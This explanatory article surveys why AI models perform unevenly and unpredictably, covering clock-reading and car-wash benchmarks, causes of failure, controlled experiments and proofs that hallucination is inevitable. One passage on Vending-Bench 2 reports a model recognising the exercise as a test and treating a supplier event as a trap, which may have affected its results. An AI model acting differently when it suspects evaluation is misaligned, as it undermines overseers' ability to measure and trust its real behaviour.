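# Uneven and unpredictable AI capabilities, and whether they limit safe deployment

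## What uneven and unpredictable capability means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from people. The same system can beat experts at one kind of task and fail at another that most people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. It is also often hard to tell in advance whether a system will succeed at a new task. This *unpredictability* is a separate property, and much of the confusion about where AI is safe to use comes from treating the two as one.

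The usual illustration of uneven capability compares mathematics with reading clocks. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model called Deep Think scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) contrasts that result with ClockBench, a test built on 180 drawings of analog clocks. People read the clocks correctly about 90% of the time, while the best model in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, read 50.6% correctly. The models' errors were also much larger, with a median of one to three hours, whereas people who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly, although it scored between 66% and 69% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that require working out a hidden rule from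 a few examples.

AI models have improved at both reading clocks and solving advanced mathematics problems, but their clock reading still lags. When ClockBench appeared in September 2025, the top score was 13.3%, as The Decoder reported. A year later it was 66.7%, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). The best model still scores more than twenty percentage points below ordinary people. The test is somewhat stricter than everyday clock reading because some faces show impossible times, which a correct answer has to flag, according to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page. In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that runs up to research level.

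A second example involves no images. Some months after the olympiad, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They advised him to walk, according to The Indian Express. A version with a car wash spread online in February 2026, according to R&D World, and the company Opper put it to 53 models, of which only 11 answered correctly. The usual explanation is that the wrong answers are based on the short distance and don't account for the unstated requirement that the car come too.

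Later models seem to do better, though the evidence is messy. In one undated poll, Opper's *i want to wash my car. the car wash is 50m away*, 13 of 17 models recommended driving, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In another with almost the same wording, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car. The Car Wash Is 50 Meters*, 22 models recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. The polls differed in both their wording and the models they included, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

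Models can also be strong at one expert task and weak at another. *DAYJOB*, the company Surge AI's own benchmark, gives models 50 professional tax assignments with the client's files attached. GPT-6 Astra, whose mathematics score is near the maximum, passes 4.8% of its attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8%. A pass requires meeting 95% of a marking rubric, so an attempt can fail even when most of the work is correct. Tax work is also hard for people. Still, anyone who treated GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score as a measure of general competence would have greatly overestimated its performance on these assignments.

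### How a language model works and how people test it

Most of these systems are *language models*, which developers train to predict the next word of a text. Each model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. During training, a separate program adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains for general readers. Developers then train the model further on conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. In ordinary use, the software uses the probabilities to choose each word with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

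Developers measure a model's capabilities with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually accuracy, the share of tasks answered correctly. It can overstate a model's ability if the training data contained the questions. According to The Yale Review, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones.

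Even an honest score can conflate capability with reliability. *Capability* is what a system can do on a kind of task under good conditions. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds in actual use, over repeated attempts and small changes of wording. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) separates the two. The firm ran 161 questions about scientific images three times on each model. The models scored fairly close together when one correct answer in three attempts was enough, but further apart when all three had to be correct. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of the 161 questions, or 64%. The stricter measure is more relevant to a buyer who needs the right answer every time.

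A score also depends on the *task distribution*, meaning how often each kind of task comes up in a given test or use. If each kind of task makes up a share *w* of the work and the system succeeds on it with frequency *s*, the overall success rate is the sum of *w* × *s* over all the kinds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 98% of written questions correctly and 50% of questions that involve reading a dial. In an office where one question in a hundred involves a dial, it succeeds 97.5% of the time. At an inspection firm where half the questions do, it succeeds 74% of the time. The model is the same in both places, and the inspection firm could not have predicted its success rate from a single leaderboard score.

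### Uneven, inconsistent and unpredictable

Jaggedness describes how unevenly an AI system performs across tasks, measured against human ability. Poor clock reading counts as a surprising weakness because people find the task easy, though nothing in the mathematics of a neural network implies that it should be easy for a model.

A model's performance can vary between attempts at the same task. After running the car-wash question once on each model, Opper's tester ran it ten more times on each. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, felix089 reported that only 5 of the 11 models that had passed the first run could answer correctly consistently. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten runs. The single run had therefore overstated how many models were reliable, and more careful marking would not have prevented this.

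A model's capability is unpredictable when people can't forecast how it will do on a task, even if its performance is consistent. GPT-5.2 consistently failed the car-wash question, scoring zero. It also scored 86.7% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about diagrams and tables, within two points of the best human expert in Stanford HAI's figures. Hardly anyone who knew its MMMU score would have predicted its score on the car-wash question.

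Even extreme unevenness is harmless by itself, as a pocket calculator shows. It multiplies faster than any accountant but can't do the rest of an accountant's job, and this causes no problems. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, conceded in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted that calculators too are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. But he argued that AI is different because it performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that it was never specifically trained on.

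That breadth makes it hard to tell where a chatbot's competence ends. A calculator's keys show what it is for, and there is no way to type in a request for tax advice. A chatbot accepts any request and returns fluent text, so its interface gives no hint of its limits. People fall back on what they know about other people, in whom one skill is usually a good guide to related ones. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can do fractions. According to the Yale Review's essay, the same inference is not reliable for AI.

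Random events can still be predictable in aggregate. No one can foresee a single spin of a roulette wheel, but casinos profit reliably because they know the frequencies. Similarly, a developer may not know which clock faces the best model will misread, but still know that it misreads about a third of them, which is enough to rule out using it to read pressure gauges. Finding such a rate takes testing, and the rate holds only for tasks like the ones tested. Testing can therefore make a model more predictable without changing the model itself. Evidence that a system sometimes fails is also not enough to show that it fails too often for the job, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

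### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that programmers could get a computer to play draughts or pass an intelligence test at an adult level far more easily than they could give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This pattern, which became known as Moravec's paradox, is uneven but fairly regular, in that abstract reasoning is easier to build into machines than the skills people use without thinking. Someone who knew the rule could have guessed in advance that AI would have trouble with clocks, but the rule is less help with the car wash or tax returns.

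The current vocabulary dates from 2023, when Mollick and several co-authors used the term "jagged technological frontier" in a study of consultants working with AI. In December 2025, Mollick recalled in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that the term described work that AI does incredibly well or incredibly badly, with little relation to how hard people would expect the work to be. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced the other common name, "jagged intelligence", in 2024. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, credits Mollick's study with the word and Karpathy with helping to popularize it.

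Both of these early uses of the word covered unevenness and surprise together, but its meaning had narrowed by the time it reached official documents. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls capabilities jagged because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. Its examples of simpler tasks are counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Some researchers now propose to quantify jaggedness in this narrower sense. The narrower sense is more useful because it leaves unpredictability as a separate question.

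Lists of weaknesses like the one in the safety report go out of date quickly, and a weakness that a developer has carefully mapped may be gone two models later. In March 2026 François Chollet, a prominent AI researcher, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions and that untrained people can solve. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September OpenAI was claiming 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. That figure came from a set-up with features that OpenAI had designed, but the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up still gave 62.7%, far above GPT-5.5's score.

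### What the unevenness looks like in the newest models

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, November 2026) asks whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mollick defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick, who used the model before its public launch, answers "almost". He thinks important gaps remain, but argues that the character of the problem has changed and that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (false answers presented as if they were correct).

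Mollick's best evidence is a website he asked the model to build. It was to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, and to make it fun. The result covered all 35 major works on Auden's list and drew on his published criticism. Mollick checked it himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors, but he found the model's taste poor. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of web pages and tests. The second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. When he asked for explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model gave confident readings that took no account of what Auden had said about the poems. Each fault took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out, but the model had caught none of them itself. He admits that he cannot always tell whether a fault comes from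 a weakness in the AI or from his not specifying what he wanted.

This is one skilled user's account of tasks that he chose himself. Mollick takes no funding from AI companies, according to his host in *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026). But independent checks are scarce, partly because of the price. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to repeat it. In Mollick's most practical trial, the model drew up a plausible plan for a small business, but he ended the experiment before finding out whether it could run one.

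*A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*, published by The Future of Being Human in June 2026, describes an earlier test that supports the same conclusion. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, wrote a paper from a single prompt. The citations were real, whereas older models had often invented them. But the paper relied on secondary sources, included some doubtful readings of published work, and was of uncertain originality.

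Results are less impressive in shopkeeping. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly. These lapses of judgment fit Mollick's description reasonably well. However, the model's output identified the exercise as a test, cited the paper that describes it, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. Some of the poor performance may therefore be specific to the test, and the model might do better or worse in a real shop.

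Mollick's claim looks sound for writing, research and programming, the work he mostly tried, but it does not extend to images. Artificial Analysis found in the same month that leading models often get scientific images wrong even after inspecting them at length, and misreading a clock is a very simple error. Where he is right, the implications are mixed for anyone who has to vouch for a system, because subtle errors are harder to catch. A benchmark can easily count wrong sums, but automatic checks miss a confident reading of an Auden poem that overlooks the poet's own view, so someone who knows Auden has to review it.

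A developer who wants to release such a system therefore needs to know why a model succeeds at one task and fails at a nearly identical one, and whether better training could ever eliminate such failures. If some will always remain, the developer also needs to know how to map them before users run into them, and how rare and well mapped they must be before a particular use is safe.

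## Why a model can be strong on one task and weak on a similar one

Researchers have proposed four main causes of a model's unevenness: how often a task appears in the training text, what developers reward in later training, what the input format leaves out, and how strongly a conspicuous detail in the question influences the answer. The causes overlap, and several can contribute to one failure. Some are more useful than others to developers trying to find weak spots before users run into them.

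### Rare tasks and improbable answers

A model that learns by predicting the next word gets far more practice with some kinds of text than with others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this should affect even tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should not matter. They expected models to do better when the task was common in internet text and when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

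One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 12 follows the same rule as a shift of 13, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online. GPT-4 decoded an example with a shift of 13 perfectly, but with a shift of 12 it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

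GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a more probable sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected errors, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. But they had predicted the direction of the effect from the training method alone, and most explanations of odd AI failures don't come with such a prediction.

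Later training has weakened the effect seen in GPT-4 but has not removed it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason in steps before answering. o1 did about as well on most rare variants as on the common ones. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

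The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes produced much more intermediate text for the rare variant. A task's rarity may therefore lead only to more intermediate text until the task is hard enough to cause errors, so a test made of easy examples would miss the gap in accuracy.

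Knowing this cause, a developer can expect trouble where a task is an unusual variant of a familiar one, or where the right answer looks odd. But the developer can't predict whether the model will fail on a particular question, and outsiders usually can't count how often a task occurs in a company's training text.

### Rewards for answers that a computer can check

After the first stage of training, developers use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. Scoring takes little effort when a program can do it, as with a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Nobody has a comparable program for judging whether a website about Auden is fun. Tax assignments fall in between, because an expert has to write a marking rubric for each one.

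If training rewards shape capability, models should be strongest on tasks whose answers are easiest to check. That fits GPT-6 Astra's strength in mathematics and weakness on tax assignments, as well as o1's gains on ciphers and sorting. But the evidence is circumstantial. Companies often change the data, model size and rewards together, and OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, so we can't tell from a difference between two models whether rewards caused it.

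Training on problems that a program can check may also improve performance on other tasks. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models for as many distinct and coherent ideas as possible on 155 open-ended scientific questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 18 ideas per question without extended reasoning and between 31 and 35 with it. Developers commonly train this kind of reasoning on checkable problems, but here it helped with a task that has no answer key. However, a second model judged the responses, and the number of ideas does not necessarily reflect their quality.

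How easily a task can be checked is only a rough guide to how well models will do it. Clock reading is about as easy to check as a task can be, since a program can draw any number of clocks, each set to a given time, yet models are still weak at it. When a task is easy to check, developers can easily reward success, but they may not have done so.

### What the input leaves out

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model may therefore receive the word "beginning" as a single number rather than as nine letters. To answer a question about the word's spelling, the model must have learned the spelling from other text. In their 2023 paper, McCoy and colleagues list sensitivity to tokens among the further weaknesses of language models.

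The acronym test shows that tokens don't make letter tasks impossible. Tokens hide the first and second letters of a word equally, yet models before o1 did much better with first letters, and o1 managed both. Because a model receives text as tokens, it depends on whatever its training text contained about spelling, so this is another example of the frequency effect.

Images go through a similar conversion. An *image encoder*, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, can preserve what the picture is of while losing exact positions and angles. A model might then recognize a clock but misread the time. The screenwriter John August reported a related weakness in *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles* (July 2026). He spent several hours trying to get leading models to solve jigsaws, with very poor results. The test was informal, and jigsaws also require planning,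 so the fault may not lie in the encoder. A cleaner experiment would present the same puzzle both as a picture and as written coordinates.

Tasks that depend on individual letters or precise positions need their own tests, however well the model scores on general questions about text or images.

### Details that pull the answer the wrong way

Irrelevant facts can make a model fail a simple problem. The Yale Review describes a test by Apple researchers in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The total is 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but a solver that assumes every number must be used subtracts five. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse when such details were added to problems.

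The car-wash question has the same structure, with a short distance as the distraction. *BrainBench* (2026) tested models on commonsense brainteasers and found an average accuracy of 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement. Its explanation is that walking to a nearby place is right in most of the situations the training text describes, so models give that familiar answer instead of the correct one.

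Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how this happens. They began with seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, and computed a score for each prompt:

*score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)*

A positive score means the model favours walking, and a negative score means it favours driving. The researchers tested the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The score fell as the distance grew, along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car. If the need for the car had determined the answer, the score would have been below zero at every distance, but the car wash only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving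 at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was already weak, even for coffee 10 metres away.

The researchers also tried to measure how much more the distance counted than the goal by changing one or the other in the prompt and recording how much the score moved. When they substituted contradictory information, the distance had 8.7 to 38 times the effect of the goal. With neutral wording, the ratio was 1.2 to 19. This ratio varies too much with the method to be treated as a fixed value, and Li and colleagues use it only as a rough indication that distance mattered more. They base their conclusions on the curves.

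They also asked whether a correct answer shows that the requirement influenced the model's choice. A model that always recommends driving passes the car-wash question by luck. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a tiny edit, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. An unstated requirement applies in only one version of each pair. *Selectivity* is the rate at which a model chooses the option that meets the requirement when it applies, minus the rate at which it chooses that option when it doesn't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the edit scores 0.

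| | Chooses that option when the requirement applies | Chooses it when the requirement is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score on a test made only of car-wash questions, but in nearly a fifth of the other cases it applied a requirement that didn't exist. All ten models in the study made this error more often than they missed a real requirement. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose the test questions.

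The models still had particular trouble when an object had to be at the destination, choosing correctly 73% of the time, against 92% or more for other types of requirement. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. This pattern predicts where errors cluster, and it held in a separate test of 500 prompts. Accuracy in that test also rose from 70% to 84% as the researchers weakened the misleading detail.

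Models that fail a task often have the relevant facts. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, caught the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases. That rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that had made a strong model fail. In some failures, the model pointed out the problem and carried on regardless, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of all the questions. When the researchers followed up on such failures by asking about the premise plainly, the models could often give the right fact.

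If a model has the relevant facts, better instructions might be enough to get it to use them, and Wu and colleagues report large gains from short prompts. However, their questions all contain a trap, so a prompt that makes a model object to everything would also score well. In twelve tests of general-purpose prompts on Li and colleagues' pairs, only one showed a reliable improvement, and it was small. Prompts can also lose their effect when they are part of longer instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that its reasoning framework produced 100% accuracy on the car-wash question in a ten-line prompt, but between 0% and 30% in a 60-line prompt from a working product.

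### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest boards

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model knows exactly what data it was trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He wrote each game as a string of tokens, in which the first sixteen give the starting board and the rest record which tile moves at each step, with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. A conventional program solved a million randomly chosen boards, and the model learned to predict the next token in those solutions.

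Bhatia then gave the model 3,000 new boards. On 2,996 it played the same moves the teaching program would have played. It solved two more by another route and failed on two. Memorization can't explain this, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion boards. But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so checking for low confidence wouldn't have caught them.

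Accuracy was near perfect on the kinds of starting board that were common in training and fell sharply on easy ones, which were rare because Bhatia chose the training boards at random. Random boards are almost always well scrambled. The chance of drawing one that is 20 moves or fewer from the solution is about one in three million, so a million draws would probably include none.

Every training solution passes through a nearly finished board, so the model had a million examples of the last move, but almost all of them came after a long series of earlier moves. The model could finish the puzzle from a nearly finished board if it had worked its way there from a scrambled position, but not if it started there. A person who understands the puzzle sees no difference between the two cases.

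Sparse training data explains the failures on easy boards as a group, but not the two failures on ordinary random boards. Someone could have predicted the weak region from how Bhatia drew his examples, but not from the 99.9% success rate alone. More testing on random boards wouldn't have helped, because by Bhatia's calculation, a person who generated a new batch every second would need about eight thousand years to find one of the boards the model failed on.

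### Tracing the errors of a small network

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a task whose intermediate step is known as well as its final answer. In each round, a network receives a board with four weights placed in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer uses only the first slot's total, which counts as low if it is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral in between. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict whether the next board will be low, neutral or high. The probabilities of these are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on.

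Tsiokos trained small networks only on the predictions, without giving them the totals, and repeated the training from three random starting points. The average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit for a pass. Yet on specially constructed sequences of boards, the worst predictions were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. The two sets of probabilities above differ by exactly 0.25 on this measure, so the network was predicting roughly as if the switch were in the wrong position.

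A simple classifier could read the first slot's total in the lower layer from a network's internal state on 97% to 98% of boards. For the four slots that the prediction never needs, it succeeded on only 5% to 10%, worse than before training. In a later set of runs, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible boards and found that the three networks made 473 errors between them. Of these, 433 (92%) were on boards with a first-slot total of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, right beside the cutoffs, although such boards are only about 4% of the total.

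The misreadings can explain only part of the failures on longer sequences. Tsiokos diagnosed 162 selected sequences, 42 of which ended in a prediction that was too far off. In 20 of these, the network had also misread the current board, though this does not show that the misreading caused the error. In 3, the fault appeared to lie in what the network carried over from earlier boards. The other 19 had no identified cause.

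Some of the experiments isolate causes. Tsiokos trained other networks to produce the totals as a separate output, then connected that output to the prediction. Misreadings fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. In another comparison, he gave the networks the exact totals. They made at most 2 misreadings when each possible total had its own input, and between 10 and 317 when he supplied the totals as ordinary numbers. The training data was identical within each comparison, so gaps in the data can't account for the differences. Adding more boards near the cutoffs didn't reliably fix the errors.

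This is a preprint by one author, who also developed the theory that inspired the task. The networks have about 40,000 adjustable numbers and are not language models, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave in the same way. Still, almost half of the diagnosed failures remained unexplained, even though Tsiokos knew every correct answer and could inspect and retrain the networks at will. Failures in a commercial model are much harder for its developer to explain.

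### Is the unevenness temporary?

In her Yale Review essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the unevenness arises because language models absorb text passively, whereas people explore, test their ideas and live with the consequences. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, describes a related flaw. He says that a model has no good mechanism for updating its knowledge after a failure. These claims are about current training methods and are separate from the formal argument that any system must fail on some questions.

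The controlled studies give this side some support, because they show models learning in an order that no person would. Bhatia's model mastered hard boards but failed on the easiest ones. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small models learning addition get the thousands digit right first and the units digit last, the reverse of the order in which people calculate. The order stayed the same even when the researchers had the models write the units first. If a model can learn to reach the right answers so differently from a person, its success on hard cases is weak evidence that it will succeed on easy ones.

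The opposing view is that more data, better training and tools will fill the gaps. Many gaps have closed quickly. Models became much better at reading clocks within a year, and o1 nearly eliminated the penalty on several rare tasks that GPT-4 had failed. Tools can also make up for a model's weaknesses. In *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*, the programmer Andrew Healey reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and hundreds of assisting models wrote a program that solves more levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, than any other published solver. The work took 14 days under his direction, and the results are self-reported. They don't show that the model could plan the moves unaided, but that doesn't matter to a user who only wants the puzzle solved.

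However, tools help only when the system uses them. A Sokoban level is obviously a search problem, and a program can confirm the solution, but the car-wash question looks like small talk and gives no sign that anything needs checking.

Combining models is another possible remedy. In the study of scientific ideas, which tested models from 2025 or earlier, teams of models outperformed every individual model because their members were strong in different fields. Stronger models also varied more from question to question, partly because the number of ideas has no upper limit, so a higher average leaves more room for spread. But even the strongest models produced very few ideas on some questions, so the worst cases had not improved along with the average.

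The post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* reports that models of early 2025 failed at sliding puzzles, tic-tac-toe and simple coaching instructions. According to a summary on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), the post argues that later success on those same tasks would provide "zero evidence" of general ability, since companies can fix any failure they read about. "Zero" is too strong, because a fix may carry over to related tasks. But the objection applies to any list of published weaknesses, and success on unpublicized tasks would be much better evidence.

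On the evidence so far, any particular weakness that researchers identify is likely to shrink, but models have continued to show surprising weaknesses over several generations. Both patterns appeared on ARC-AGI-3, where leading models scored near zero on the puzzles at first and far higher within months. A record of how models perform on their first encounter with new kinds of task that people find easy would settle the dispute. If those first scores rise steadily from one generation to the next, the gaps are filling in, but if they stay near zero, developers are only fixing the gaps that someone has already found.

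## The argument that every system must fail on some questions

Developers fix many weaknesses soon after someone finds them. Some researchers argue that this work can never end, because there will always be a harder question. Informally, the argument runs as follows:

1. A finished AI system is a program of some fixed size.
2. Questions have no upper limit of complexity.
3. So some question is too complex for the system.
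4. So no system never fails.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) come close to this wording in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, where they argue that a model of limited complexity can't exactly reproduce truths of unlimited complexity.

The third line doesn't follow from the first two. Given enough memory and time, a program of a few lines can add numbers of any length, because one short rule answers all of the infinitely many possible sums. The argument therefore needs questions whose answers follow no rule shorter than the system itself.

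Mohsin and colleagues use a counting argument to show that every system must fail on some questions. If each of the 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones is a yes-or-no question, there are 2^1024 possible answer keys. Fewer than 2^1001 programs are at most 1,000 bits long, and each produces at most one key. So these programs can produce fewer than one key in eight million. For any other key, every one of them gets at least one question wrong.

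Most of these answer keys look random, like a record of coin flips. Some real facts are similarly arbitrary, such as the specific dates and details about obscure people or things that Mohsin and colleagues mention. The informal argument is sound for such facts, since no fixed memory can hold an unlimited number of them. But arithmetic follows rules, and the counting argument gives no reason to expect mistakes there.

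The conclusion is much older than language models. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) pointed out that a machine that answers yes-or-no questions will get some wrong or never answer them, however long it runs. One such question is whether a second machine, described to the first, will ever answer "yes" to anything. The first machine must fail on this question if the second bears a certain relation to it. Turing had already told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*.

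### What "never fails" can mean

Turing allowed for two kinds of failure, a wrong answer and no answer, and people who say that a system "never fails" often don't make clear which they mean. They may mean that it never gives a wrong answer. That is easy to achieve, since a program can reply "I don't know" to every question, but such a program is useless.

They may instead mean that the system always gives a right answer, which is a far more demanding standard and the one the impossibility proofs rule out.

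In everyday life, people who call a system safe usually mean that it fails less often than some rate they will tolerate, such as once in a million uses. A proof that the system must fail on some questions doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show how often anyone asks those questions.

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) argues that better designs, better data and fact-checking can't eliminate hallucination, because every stage of a model's operation has a non-zero probability of producing it. But the paper blurs the difference between a non-zero probability and one high enough to matter. The probability could be one in ten or one in ten billion, and most people would accept the second.

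### The diagonal proof

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a formal proof. It treats a language model as a *computable function*, meaning a program that takes any text as input and always finishes with an output. It treats the truth as another function, which gives exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from the truth on even one input. This definition is broader than the usual one because any mismatch counts, however the model presents it.

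The proof starts with a list of systems, h1, h2, h3 and so on. The list can be infinite, but a program must be able to generate it. Xu and colleagues note that every existing language model fits on such a list. Each stage of a model's training is a separate entry, so the proof still applies to a model that is trained for longer. A second list, q1, q2, q3 and so on, contains every possible question.

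The next step is to choose the correct answers so that every system fails on some questions. The correct answer to question number *n* can be anything that none of the first *n* systems gives. In the invented example below, it is the smallest whole number that none of them gives. Bold type marks the answers this rules out.

| | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | **0** | **1** | **0** |
| h2 | 1 | **0** | **2** |
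| h3 | 1 | 2 | **1** |
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 3 |

On q1 the truth only has to differ from h1's answer, so h2 and h3 can be right, as they happen to be here. From q2 onwards it must also differ from h2's answer, so h2 is wrong on all of those questions. On q3 it must differ from all three systems' answers. The system in 500th place may get the first 499 questions right, but it is wrong on all the rest. Every system on the list therefore fails on infinitely many questions. There is always an answer left to be the true one, because only a finite number are ruled out on each question. Mathematicians call this method *diagonalization*, after the diagonal of the table, and it goes back to Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century work on infinite sets.

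A program can compute this truth by running the first *n* systems on question *n* and choosing an answer that none of them gave. A perfect system for this truth therefore exists, but it isn't on the list. To apply the proof to a single model, Xu and colleagues list only the versions of that model at every stage of its training. So every model has some truth that it gets wrong infinitely often, though that truth may differ between models.

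The proof doesn't connect the constructed truth with anything people ask. If q7 were a question about multiplication, its "correct" answer would depend on which programs came first in the list. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to real models because the formal world is part of the real one. That is enough to show that every real model fails to reproduce some function, but not that it fails at arithmetic, medicine or any other subject its users care about.

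They also acknowledge that the proof doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational limits. Reading a clock and deciding whether to drive to a car wash are presumably within those limits, since some models sometimes get them right. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the uneven performance that makes current models hard to trust.

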